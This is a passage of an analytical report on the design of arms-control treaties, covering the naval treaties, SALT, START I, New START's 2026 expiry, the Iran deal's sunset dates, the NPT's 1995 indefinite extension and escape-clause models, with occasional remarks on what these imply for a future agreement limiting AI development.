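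Meanwhile, the powers kept using the old treaties' procedures. In December 1936, Britain invoked an exception in the London treaty to keep five old cruisers, and Saito informed Washington that Japan would respond by keeping one of its own, the 3,120-ton *Tsushima*. The powers were also preparing for the limits to end. In 1934 Roosevelt had persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years, which would bring the US fleet up to the treaty limits. Britain laid down two battleships, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, on January 1, 1937, the day after the treaty expired. Japan ordered the battleship *Yamato* that March. With a displacement of about 64,000 tons and 18-inch guns, it far exceeded the old limits. Designers had been working on it since 1934, the year Saito gave his assurance.

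*Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) traces Japan's decision to the navy's demands in 1934 and to civilian leaders too weak to overrule it. The Naval Institute's history adds broader causes. Governments in the 1920s thought that cutting naval budgets would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s spending on warships was helping to revive their economies. Navies had also become a measure of national standing, so Japan insisted on parity, which Britain and the United States refused. None of these causes depended on the end date in Article XXIII, and a Japanese government under the same pressures would probably have left a permanent treaty that allowed withdrawal. The date did determine when the dispute came to a head, because the navy's opponents could not postpone the question beyond 1934 without committing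 Japan for longer.

### SALT, START I and the Moscow Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limit on long-range offensive weapons in 1972, together with the ABM Treaty. This interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze each side's number of missile launchers for five years while they negotiated a fuller agreement. The United States put pressure on the talks by declaring that failure to reach one in that time could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty.

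The talks to replace the SALT I interim agreement outlasted its five-year term. In September 1977, days before the agreement expired, the United States and the Soviet Union each announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the limits while negotiations continued, so long as the other showed the same restraint. The United States did not carry out its threat to leave the ABM Treaty.

The two sides signed a second agreement, SALT II, in 1979, which was to run until the end of 1985. It never entered into force, because President Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments said they would respect its main limits. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violations and exceeded a limit itself in November 1986, nearly a year after SALT II would have expired. By then, informal restraint had lasted about nine years, almost twice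 the term of the original agreement. It was easier to sustain because each side counted the other's launchers mainly by satellite, so monitoring did not depend on a legal right to send inspectors.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in 1991, and it took effect in December 1994. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, and relied heavily on inspections. Finke regards it as perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement to limit AI. Article XVII set a fifteen-year term, which the parties could agree to extend by five years at a time.

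By 2009 the United States and Russia both wanted lower limits than those in START I, and Russia also wanted less intrusive inspections. They chose to negotiate a replacement instead of extending the treaty, but had not finished when START I expired on December 5. The day before, Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working together in the spirit of the treaty. Both arsenals were already below START I's limits, so this promise of restraint required little of either side. But it could not give foreign inspectors the access and legal protection that the treaty had provided. American monitors had to leave the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk, where they had been stationed for two decades, and inspections did not resume until New START was in force in 2011.

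The two countries also concluded the Moscow Treaty in 2002, while START I was still in force. Each agreed to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by December 31, 2012, the same day the treaty was due to expire. Neither side had to meet the limit before that date or stay within it afterward. The treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which would end three years before the Moscow Treaty did. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011, before the limit was due to take effect.

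### New START

New START took effect on February 5, 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each conduct up to eighteen inspections a year. Article XIV gave it a ten-year term and let the parties agree to extend it by no more than five years.

The United States and Russia almost let New START expire in February 2021. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join arms talks and Russia to freeze all its nuclear warheads, including the short-range ones that the treaty did not cover. Russia preferred a five-year extension without conditions. President Biden accepted that after taking office on January 20, 2021, and the extension entered into force on February 3, two days before the treaty would have expired. The Senate did not have to vote again because it had already approved the extension clause along with the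 treaty. The clause could not be used a second time, so binding limits after February 2026 would require a new agreement.

Verification under New START ended well before the treaty did. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced it was suspending its participation, alleging, as Finke notes, that the United States was not complying. The treaty had no suspension clause, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits until the treaty expired but stopped sharing data on its forces. The United States withheld its own data in response, so for the last three years each side had to rely mainly on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying.

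In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Two days later, the American arms-control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Under the deal, neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a new agreement. The two countries seemed to agree on little about what it should contain.

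Six months after New START lapsed, Russia and the United States were not talking, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions for a time, and Washington had said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Russian state media gave Moscow's side of the dispute. RT en Español's *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026) reported that Russia wanted any new count to include NATO's combined arsenal. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the lapse on Washington.

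In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026). China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. At the start of December 2026, no treaty limited the size of American or Russian nuclear forces.

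Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes New START's expiry as leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. Binding limits on long-range offensive weapons had lapsed before, and none was in force between October 1977 and December 1994. But the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses throughout that period, and the INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles of shorter range from 1988. Both treaties had ended by the time New START expired.

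When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it required annual reports and certifications on Russian compliance. These requirements expired with the treaty, according to an article listed with NTI's *Three Strikes*, so Congress lost a source of information just when the legal limits on Russia ended.

### The Iran deal's series of dates

In the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, together with the European Union. The deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, although a UN Security Council resolution endorsed it and gave legal force to the arrangements for UN sanctions. Its main provisions were due to end one after another:

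| Scheduled end | Provision |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN restrictions on conventional arms sales to and from Iran |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on Iran's ballistic missile program |
| October 2025 | The right to bring back earlier UN sanctions |
| January 2026 | The limit of 5,060 working centrifuges for enriching uranium |
| January 2031 | The limits on how far Iran could enrich uranium and how much it could keep |
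| About 2041 | Monitoring of Iran's uranium ore concentrate |
| None | Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons |

Supporters expected to learn more about Iran's intentions while the strictest limits were in force, as in the learning model. They also pointed out that monitoring would outlast those limits. Critics replied that Iran could comply for fifteen years and then build a large enrichment industry without breaking the deal. Trump used this argument when he withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, more than twelve years before the enrichment limits were due to end. He also objected to Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, so later end dates alone might not have kept the United States in.

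In 2019 Iran began exceeding the limits set by the 2015 nuclear deal, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, compared with the 3.67 percent allowed. The scheduled end of the deal's centrifuge limit in January 2026 therefore had no practical effect.

The right to restore sanctions was due to expire on October 18, 2025, and this date had more effect. Under the UN resolution, a participant could complain of a serious failure to comply, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by blocking action the way they could in most sanctions disputes.

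France, Germany and Britain had not restored the sanctions despite years of breaches by Iran. They began the procedure to restore them on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before their right to use it was due to expire. They offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran resumed talks with the United States, gave inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium. The two sides did not reach a deal, and the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. The sanctions returned at the end of September.

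The Europeans acted partly because the date was approaching and partly because Iran had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. Without an end date on their right to restore sanctions, they could have kept the threat in reserve during further talks. Russia, China and Iran rejected the return of sanctions and declared that the resolution had expired on October 18 as planned, so governments now disagree about whether the sanctions are in force.

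### What an end date changes

As the naval treaties neared their end, governments had reason to build up to the limits or design ships that exceeded them, because warships gave them more bargaining power and protected them if the talks failed. This was the reverse of the hold-up problem in Harstad's climate model, where investment weakens a country's position in the next negotiation. Some of this work would have happened anyway, since the long pause in construction had left Britain with aging battleships. Under New START, both countries kept warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles after the treaty expired, which made preparation cheaper and harder to see. Finke expects a similar problem with a time limit on AI development, because developers confident that the limit will lapse could use the final period to prepare for its end.

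Governments also used an approaching end date to demand a different agreement. Japan wanted equality with the two larger naval powers, but they refused. The United States wanted China included in nuclear limits, but China refused. Because New START was about to expire, the United States could press its demand by leaving Putin's offer unanswered, without having to withdraw from the treaty.

Numerical limits proved easier to continue informally than inspections. Both sides kept observing the SALT limits after they lost legal force because satellites could still be used to check compliance, but a promise in 2009 was not enough to keep American monitors at Votkinsk. When a term ends, related bargains may end too. Japan had accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly in exchange for the freeze on Pacific fortifications, and its notice in 1934 ended both. Even a clause with no end date may fail when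 circumstances change. The submarine rules of 1930 were still in force in December 1941, when the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

START I is the clearest case of expiry itself causing the loss. Neither government wanted inspections to stop altogether, but they stopped for more than a year because the replacement treaty was late. The Washington treaty and the Iran deal had each lost the support of a major participant before their main limits were due to end, and their end dates mostly affected when the final dispute happened.

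New START falls between these cases. Verification had broken down years earlier for reasons unrelated to the end date. But either country could have left the treaty on three months' notice at any time after 2011, and neither did, even during the war in Ukraine. Trump withdrew from other arms treaties but not from this one, in either of his terms. Its numerical limits might therefore have remained legally binding after February 2026 if ending them had required one of the governments to act.

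## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty was made permanent in 1995

Like New START, the NPT had a fixed initial term, but its drafters let a majority of the parties decide how long to extend it. On May 11, 1995, the parties made the treaty permanent at a conference in New York.

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and must accept inspections of their nuclear facilities. Every party must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, a duty that falls mainly on the five. In 1968 and again in 1995, governments argued about how long the other members should bind themselves while the five kept their weapons.

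### Why the first term was 25 years

The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting, and both wanted a permanent treaty. Their separate drafts of 1965 and joint text of August 1967 set no end date. Shaker's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) quotes the American official William Foster telling the Senate that any deadline would tempt governments to consider building nuclear weapons as soon as it passed.

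Some of the strongest objections to a permanent treaty came from American allies. Italy's delegate said it would put future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst as the world changed. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), Italy and West Germany worried that NATO might dissolve, and they wanted to keep open the possibility of a European institution with its own nuclear weapons. They were also unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, adds that West European governments doubted the treaty would stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and did not want to be stuck in it if it failed. West Germany reportedly preferred a term of five or ten years.

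Switzerland had another reason for wanting a fixed term. It thought the nuclear powers could use the period to limit their arsenals, and the other parties could look at the results before deciding whether to renew. Italy also thought the prospect of governments leaving at the end of a term would push the nuclear powers toward disarmament.

Italy proposed a term of *X* years, renewed automatically for every government that had not given six months' notice of leaving, so each country would have decided for itself. In January 1968 the American and Soviet chairmen of the talks offered a different compromise, which became Article X.2 of the treaty. Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods".

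Shaker mentions one possible reason for choosing 25 years, which is that the nuclear era was barely that old and negotiators could expect at least as much technical change in the next quarter century. Spain asked for 20 years. Brazil and India objected that even 25 would legitimize the growth of the existing arsenals. Italy proposed its own clause again, with 25 years in place of *X*, but Canada and the United States opposed it because it would have let governments withdraw without explaining themselves to the UN Security Council.

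### What the majority could decide

Article X.2 gave the conference three choices: make the treaty permanent, extend it for one more fixed period after which it would end, or extend it for a series of periods. In 1989, Thomas Graham suggested in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* that the last option would allow an endless chain of 25-year terms, with the parties meeting at the end of each to certify that the treaty was working.

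Shaker and Graham agree that the conference had no power to end the treaty immediately. Graham conceded that a one-week extension would be technically legal, though contrary to the spirit of the clause. He also argued that if the conference reached no decision, the treaty would stay in force until a majority made one. This rule is not in the treaty's text, and in 1988 India and Nigeria had told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham was general counsel of the US arms control agency and wanted to deprive critics of the threat of expiry. But the negotiating record gives his argument some support, since Egypt had accepted the clause in 1968 only on condition that it could not be used to end the treaty after 25 years.

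If Graham was right, the NPT, unlike START I, would have continued after its first term even if the parties had failed to agree on an extension. Article X.2 also let a majority bind the other parties, which an ordinary amendment does not do. A government outvoted in 1995 would have had to accept the result or withdraw under the supreme-interests clause. The procedure was simple, but it let the conference decide only the treaty's duration. Graham argued that any new condition on the treaty's continuation would need a formal amendment, which each nuclear-weapon state could veto.

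### Permanence against leverage

Foster's warning about deadlines was still the main argument for permanence a generation later. Graham wrote that if governments knew the treaty might end on a certain date, they would feel pressure to be ready to build weapons the day after. He added that trade in reactors and nuclear fuel depended on confidence that buyers would not use them to make bombs. Iraq's secret weapons program and North Korea's threat to leave the treaty strengthened these arguments in the early 1990s. South Africa, which had recently dismantled its own nuclear weapons, told the conference that any weakening of the treaty would endanger countries like itself.

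Opponents of making the treaty permanent feared losing leverage. They argued that the nuclear powers had a reason to disarm and to share civilian technology as long as the non-nuclear members could refuse a future extension. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the conference, shared this view. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) records that he would have preferred 25-year periods that renewed automatically unless a majority voted against.

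The debate was also about what the treaty had achieved in its first 25 years. Supporters of permanence could point to the INF Treaty and START I. But in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate said that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, compared with 38,700 in 1970, and that the other three had grown from 400 warheads to almost 1,200. He called indefinite extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear powers. Nigeria's delegate thought it would remove the urge to negotiate disarmament quickly.

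Egypt objected to making the treaty permanent because Israel had never joined it and ran nuclear facilities that inspectors could not visit. A permanent NPT would bind Israel's neighbors without placing any similar duty on Israel.

Both sides probably overstated how much the choice between permanence and rolling periods mattered. Malaysia's delegate said that 25-year periods with automatic renewal would in effect have extended the treaty indefinitely while giving the parties a legal basis for judging one another's conduct. If so, the plan carried little of the danger that Foster had described, but it also offered only modest leverage. A majority of the world's governments would have had to vote to end a treaty that kept their own neighbors from acquiring nuclear weapons, and they could have done so only once every 25 years.

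### Building the majority

By the time of the conference the treaty had 178 parties, so a decision needed 90 votes. Accounts differ on where governments initially stood on extension. According to Selezneva (2025), *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, most were still undecided in the early 1990s. According to the publisher's summary of Onderco (2021), *Networked Nonproliferation*, a majority opposed extension and experts expected a limited one.

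Article X.2 required a majority of all the parties, so an absent government in effect counted as a vote against. Barely half the parties came to a preparatory meeting in September 1994, which alarmed Western diplomats. An American assessment from that October, *The Politics of NPT Extension* (1994), described a consensus as unlikely but a simple majority as achievable if the United States and its allies kept up a high-level diplomatic effort.

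That effort included some concessions. The United States dropped its demand that the treaty to ban all nuclear tests, then under negotiation, let members withdraw easily after ten years. On April 11, 1995, six days before the conference opened, the Security Council adopted a resolution on the security of non-nuclear members. Dhanapala and Rydell nevertheless say the nuclear powers tried to concede as little as possible, since they offered almost nothing new on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's other disputed subjects, such as access to civilian technology.

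The conference opened on April 17 with 175 parties present. The Acronym Institute counted 79 speeches in the opening debate that favored indefinite extension, but only 35 of these called for unconditional extension. Seven Arab states tied their support to universal membership, three states were opposed and eighteen expressed no preference. Declared supporters were therefore just short of a majority.

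Western governments and Russia had decided to prove their majority before any vote took place, by finding as many co-sponsors as possible for a single resolution. Canada gathered the signatures. It had at least 90 by the third week, according to the Acronym Institute, and on May 5, the last day for proposals, the conference had three texts before it:

| Sponsor | How long the treaty would last | What came with the extension | Support |
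|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Indefinitely | Nothing | 103 states, and 8 more later |
| Mexico | Indefinitely | Calls for a test ban, an end to the production of nuclear weapons and of material for them, security assurances and stronger reviews | Mexico alone |
| Indonesia | Successive 25-year periods, each starting automatically unless the parties voted against it | A duty on review conferences to set specific objectives | 11 states, and 3 more later |

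The sponsor counts come from the conference's official record. Dhanapala and Rydell give Canada 104 co-sponsors, perhaps because they count Canada separately. Both figures exceed the 90 Canada needed.

Canada could not count on the vote of every co-sponsor of its proposal, since many also liked the Mexican text. Dhanapala did not consider the result certain. Much therefore depended on the voting method, which governments had been arguing about for months. The Non-Aligned Movement, a loose grouping of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, wanted a secret ballot to protect its members from pressure. The Western states and Russia's former allies wanted each country to vote by name. Even some governments that supported making the treaty permanent asked for a secret ballot, which Dhanapala and Rydell interpret as an assertion of independence.

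Hours before the conference opened, the delegates agreed on most of the procedure. They would vote on all the proposals at once and, if none won a majority, drop the least popular and vote again. They never settled whether the vote would be secret, so the UN staff prepared for both kinds of ballot. Malaysia's delegate later said that a secret vote would have produced a different outcome. Nobody can check this, but the dispute helps explain why the signatures Canada collected in support of permanence mattered so much. A government that had publicly sponsored permanence could not easily vote against it in an open ballot, but could have done so unnoticed in a secret one.

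### Pressure and persuasion

In 2018 Onderco and the historian Leopoldo Nuti brought together diplomats who had taken part in the conference and compared their memories with archival documents. The resulting *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) shows that Western governments were intent on preventing the Non-Aligned Movement from uniting against permanence. The movement had enough members to block any option, but its foreign ministers and diplomats failed to agree on a position when they met in Bandung, Indonesia, in the second week of the conference. South Africa and Benin had led the case for indefinite extension, and other members strongly criticized South Africa at Bandung. But the diplomats recalled that other members found it hard to contradict the government of Nelson Mandela, who had become president only a year earlier.

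Participants also recalled direct pressure from the White House, which asked Mexico's leader to silence the head of the Mexican delegation and Venezuela's leader to remove the head of the Venezuelan one. Dhanapala and Rydell describe the effects without attributing them to this pressure. They found Mexico's Miguel Marín Bosch, a well-known champion of disarmament, "unusually subdued", and they report that Venezuela's ambassador left the conference, apparently because he disagreed with his government's policy. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, said afterward that of course powerful countries had applied pressure.

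Onderco doubts that pressure alone explains the result, because the United States could not have coerced all its opponents. He also finds the main rival theories incomplete. A theory that stresses the value of existing institutions can explain why the treaty survived but does little to explain why governments made it permanent. His own explanation relies on the ties among states and their representatives. One example in the oral history is the Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation, whose seminars had brought together diplomats from opposing camps for years. One of its leaders, Ben Sanders, advised Dhanapala at the conference and helped draft the wording of the extension.

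### The package

If the nuclear powers had relied only on collecting signatures for permanence, they would have won a narrow and resentful majority. Dhanapala wanted a decision without a vote because he thought a public split over the treaty's duration would weaken confidence in it. He therefore looked for an accompanying measure that could make permanence acceptable to governments that wanted a shorter term.

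On April 19, South Africa had offered a way to reconcile the two sides. Its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, supported indefinite extension but also proposed a set of principles to serve as a "yardstick" of how well each party kept its promises. The origin of the idea is disputed. Sven Jurschewsky, who planned Canada's strategy, said that he and the South African diplomat Peter Goosen first discussed it at a pool table during a nonproliferation seminar in England, and wrote a draft together the day before the conference. Abdul Minty, a senior South African official, replied that Goosen had no authority for such talks and that the principles came from an internal debate that Minty had led. Du Preez, in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, credits Goosen as the visionary behind South Africa's role. If Jurschewsky is right, the proposal came partly from Canada, which was collecting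 signatures for indefinite extension without conditions.

Dhanapala negotiated the details with representatives of about 25 countries, chosen to cover the main groups and points of view. Most delegations took no part in the drafting. The result was three decisions and, at the last moment, a resolution.

The first decision strengthened the review process. From then on the parties would hold a review conference every five years, whether or not a majority asked for one, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before it, so they would meet in four years out of every five. The preparatory meetings would discuss substance as well as procedure, and the reviews would "look forward as well as back". For governments that had wanted rolling extensions, more frequent scrutiny partly replaced the leverage they were giving up. Indonesia, which had led those governments, helped shape the decision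 and insisted on linking it to the principles.

The second decision, on principles and objectives, set the standards for that scrutiny. It called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by the end of 1996 and for early talks on ending the production of material for nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers also promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The decision also covered inspections, security assurances, civilian nuclear energy and regional zones free of nuclear weapons. It allowed South Africa to justify its support for permanence. It may also have kept Canada's majority together, since participants in the oral history doubted that all the co-sponsors would have honored their signatures without getting something in return.

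The third decision extended the treaty indefinitely. Dhanapala's first draft had the conference decide this "by consensus". He removed the phrase because some governments would accept that most parties wanted permanence but would not say that they wanted it themselves. The final text declares that the treaty shall continue in force indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome, which opponents could let pass as a statement of fact.

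Of the three decisions, only the extension was legally binding. Dhanapala described the other two as politically binding, and the nuclear powers took care to keep them from becoming conditions on the extension, even having the three decisions listed on separate lines. Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, call the decisions "interlinked but not conditional". Iran's delegate, however, called the result a conditional indefinite extension on the day of the decision. Graham's 1989 analysis favors the nuclear powers on the legal point, since the conference could not add conditions without amending the treaty.

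The non-nuclear states may have settled for less than they could have obtained. Former diplomats recalled that the United States had been ready to consider a binding promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, but never needed to offer it. The five nuclear powers had discussed the idea before the conference, but China would not change its position, so it is uncertain whether the others could have made such a promise together.

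### The Middle East resolution

On May 9, when the three decisions were almost complete, fourteen Arab states introduced a resolution that criticized Israel's uninspected nuclear facilities and called on it to join the treaty. Egypt had told the United States in 1994 that it could not support a long extension unless Israel took a concrete step toward membership, and Israel had taken none.

Egypt knew by then that it could not stop the extension. But the effort to avoid a vote gave it leverage, because any state could spoil that effort by asking for one. Egypt insisted that the conference either vote on both the extension and the Middle East resolution or adopt both without a vote. The United States wanted Israel's name removed from the resolution, so it bypassed the Egyptian delegation and appealed to President Mubarak, without success.

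Dhanapala delayed the session by a day and borrowed language from a committee's report that called on all states still outside the treaty to join. The new resolution also called for inspections of nuclear facilities in the Middle East and for a zone there free of weapons of mass destruction. The Arab sponsors would not put their names to a text that did not mention Israel, so Dhanapala asked the treaty's depositaries, the United States, Britain and Russia, to sponsor it instead, and they agreed.

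Dhanapala and Rydell believe that the conference could not have adopted the extension without a vote if this dispute had been left unresolved, and the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* agrees. Onderco thinks the treaty would have been made permanent anyway. These judgments are compatible because Canada had enough support to win a vote, but the conference needed the Middle East resolution to avoid holding one.

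### Adoption on May 11

The session began at 12:10 p.m., two hours late. The sponsors of the three rival texts had already agreed not to pursue them. Dhanapala noted that a majority for indefinite extension clearly existed, and said he would take the three decisions as adopted without a vote if nobody objected. Nobody did. He then read out a last change that Iran had requested to the Middle East resolution, and the conference adopted the resolution too.

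Some delegations objected after the decision, when they explained their positions. Malaysia's delegate said that the decision lacked the conference's consensus. Syria could not agree to the extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty, and Nigeria stated for the record that it could not support the extension. Jordan still thought Indonesia's plan was the best solution but had deferred to the majority. Because there was no ballot, it is unknown how many governments would have voted against making the treaty permanent.

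The delegates also had to review how the parties had carried out the treaty since 1990, but the conference ended the next day without an agreed declaration. The extension had taken up much of the time, and the committee on disarmament was badly divided.

### Comparison with the learning model

In 2019 Koremenos still cited the NPT negotiations as evidence that uncertainty leads governments to choose a finite term. The order of events matches her learning model, with a trial period first and permanent terms afterward. The length of the trial also fits, because it took decades to learn whether the treaty was holding back the spread of nuclear weapons. A country might go without nuclear weapons for a few years for many other reasons.

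Western European governments also seem to have changed their position because of their experience with the treaty. Italy and West Germany had feared being bound by it while other countries acquired nuclear weapons. By 1995 few countries had done so, and France, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the treaty's permanence. But the end of the Cold War had also changed their situation, so experience with the treaty doesn't fully explain the shift.

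The parties' use of their experience fits the model less well. In the model, they use it to renegotiate the division of gains. Many non-nuclear states had concluded that the nuclear powers were giving up too little, but Article X.2 let the conference change only the treaty's duration, so the correction had to be made through political promises. The model also assumes two governments that must both accept the new terms, whereas in New York a majority could bind the rest, and pressure had won part of that majority. Finally, the model leaves out Switzerland's purpose in wanting a fixed term in 1967, which was to influence the nuclear powers' behavior.

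Experience led Egypt to the opposite conclusion from Western Europe's. In 1967 it had supported an indefinite treaty, but in 1995, with Israel still outside the NPT, its ambassador told the conference that Egypt favored a limited extension and that the treaty should become universal before it became permanent. The majority's decision to make the treaty permanent also bound Egypt.

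## How a right to withdraw is built

Since the NPT was extended indefinitely in 1995, a government unhappy with it can no longer wait for it to expire. It can lawfully leave only with every other party's consent or by using the treaty's withdrawal clause, which requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons is less useful to its members if any of them can leave, so it is not obvious why the drafters included the clause.

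### Why states let each other leave

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments don't know how a treaty will turn out, so they join more readily and accept stricter duties if they can leave when it goes badly. But the same clause lets a government leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this have less reason to spend money on complying. Drafters therefore want exit to be easy enough that governments will sign but hard enough that they won't leave over a temporary difficulty.

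An exit clause also gives states an alternative to cheating. Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties* that scholars of international relations had usually assumed that governments had only two options, to comply or to violate. A state that leaves by the rules announces its plans in advance, so the other parties can scrutinize them and prepare, which they can't do when a state stays in and cheats without warning.

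The trade-off between easy and hard exit is clearest in a model of the escape clause, a milder device that lets a party breach an obligation temporarily while staying in the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, describe two countries that have agreed to keep their tariffs low. Each year, an unpredictable shock, such as a surge of imports or a new technology, changes how hard firms press their government for protection. Each government knows the pressure it faces this year, but not the pressure on its partner or what either will face later.

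Let *B* be what a government would gain this year by raising tariffs while its partner keeps its own low. The treaty allows this if the government pays a penalty *k*, for example by lowering some other tariff. Let *K* be the largest penalty a government would pay to keep the agreement alive. If *B* is smaller than *k*, the government complies. If *B* is larger than *k*, and *k* is no more than *K*, it pays, raises its tariffs and returns to compliance the next year. If both exceed *K*, it abandons the agreement for good. The agreement therefore survives a shock as long as:

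min(*B*, *k*) ≤ *K*

Some invented figures show the range of workable penalties. Suppose the agreement is worth $5 million a year to each government and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Keeping the agreement is then worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) × $5 million, or $45 million, which is roughly *K*. (In the full model, *K* also accounts for future crises.) Suppose also that a government would gain $10 million by raising tariffs in an ordinary year and $60 million in a crisis.

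| Penalty for using the clause | In an ordinary year | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Pays and raises tariffs | Pays and raises tariffs |
| $30 million | Complies | Pays, raises tariffs, then returns |
| $80 million | Complies | Leaves for good |

Any penalty between $10 million and $45 million works in this example. Below that range, the governments use the clause every year, and the agreement lasts but achieves little. Above it, a government in crisis leaves the agreement instead of using the clause, because leaving is cheaper.

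Without an escape clause, the governments can rely only on the threat that one violation will end cooperation permanently. Writing *P* for the yearly value of cooperation, *N* for the value of a trade war and *B*ₘₐₓ for the largest possible gain from cheating, Rosendorff and Milner find that this threat works only if the discount factor δ satisfies:

δ > *B*ₘₐₓ / (*P* − *N* + *B*ₘₐₓ)

With the figures above, the discount factor δ would have to exceed 60/65, or about 0.92. These governments have a δ of 0.9, so their agreement would collapse in the first crisis. An escape clause with a suitable penalty would prevent that.

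A government pays the penalty because it wants its partner to believe that it will comply again next year, so no outside authority has to collect it. An international organization only has to confirm the payment. The clause also eases the bargaining problem that Fearon described, because a government that can later get temporary relief from a bad term has less reason to hold out for a perfect one at the start.

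### How well the model fits trade and arms

Trade practice supports the prediction that governments use an escape route more often when they have to give up less to use it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade treaty from 1947 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, let a member protect an industry that imports had seriously injured, but the member had to compensate the exporting countries or accept retaliation. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments used this escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used the rules against dumping, which required no compensation, more than two thousand times after 1970. In the negotiations that created the WTO, governments made the escape clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for its first three years of use, and they banned one of the informal substitutes for it.

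Review by outside judges can limit the use of an escape clause, as the penalty in the model is meant to do. Helfer cites research by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, who found that compensation and retaliation had come to play a trivial role even while governments kept using the GATT clause. The burden of proof came to restrain governments instead. They had to show that their circumstances met the treaty's criteria, and other members could challenge the claim before WTO judges. Several did so when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

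Arms treaties generally do not let a party suspend its obligations temporarily. Rosendorff and Milner observe that the ABM and INF treaties and most of the SALT agreements allow no temporary escape, though some allow withdrawal. They suggest that sudden domestic pressure matters less in arms control, where the military often helps to shape the treaty and the public is less organized. The lasting effects of a breach may explain the pattern just as well. A government can remove a tariff after two years and leave its partner roughly where it was, but it cannot undo what it has learned from two years of testing missiles. If temporary breaches have lasting effects, partners will not tolerate them, and a government that needs relief from the treaty can only withdraw.

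A withdrawal clause rarely sets a penalty. Instead, a state that leaves must wait, explain itself in public or keep some of its duties afterward. These conditions can take the place of the penalty *k*, and they can likewise be too lenient or too strict.

### Leaving as a means of pressure

Some governments that give notice of withdrawal want to change the treaty more than they want to leave it. Helfer draws here on the economist Albert Hirschman, who described how members of a failing organization choose between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). A credible threat to leave can give a member's complaints more influence.

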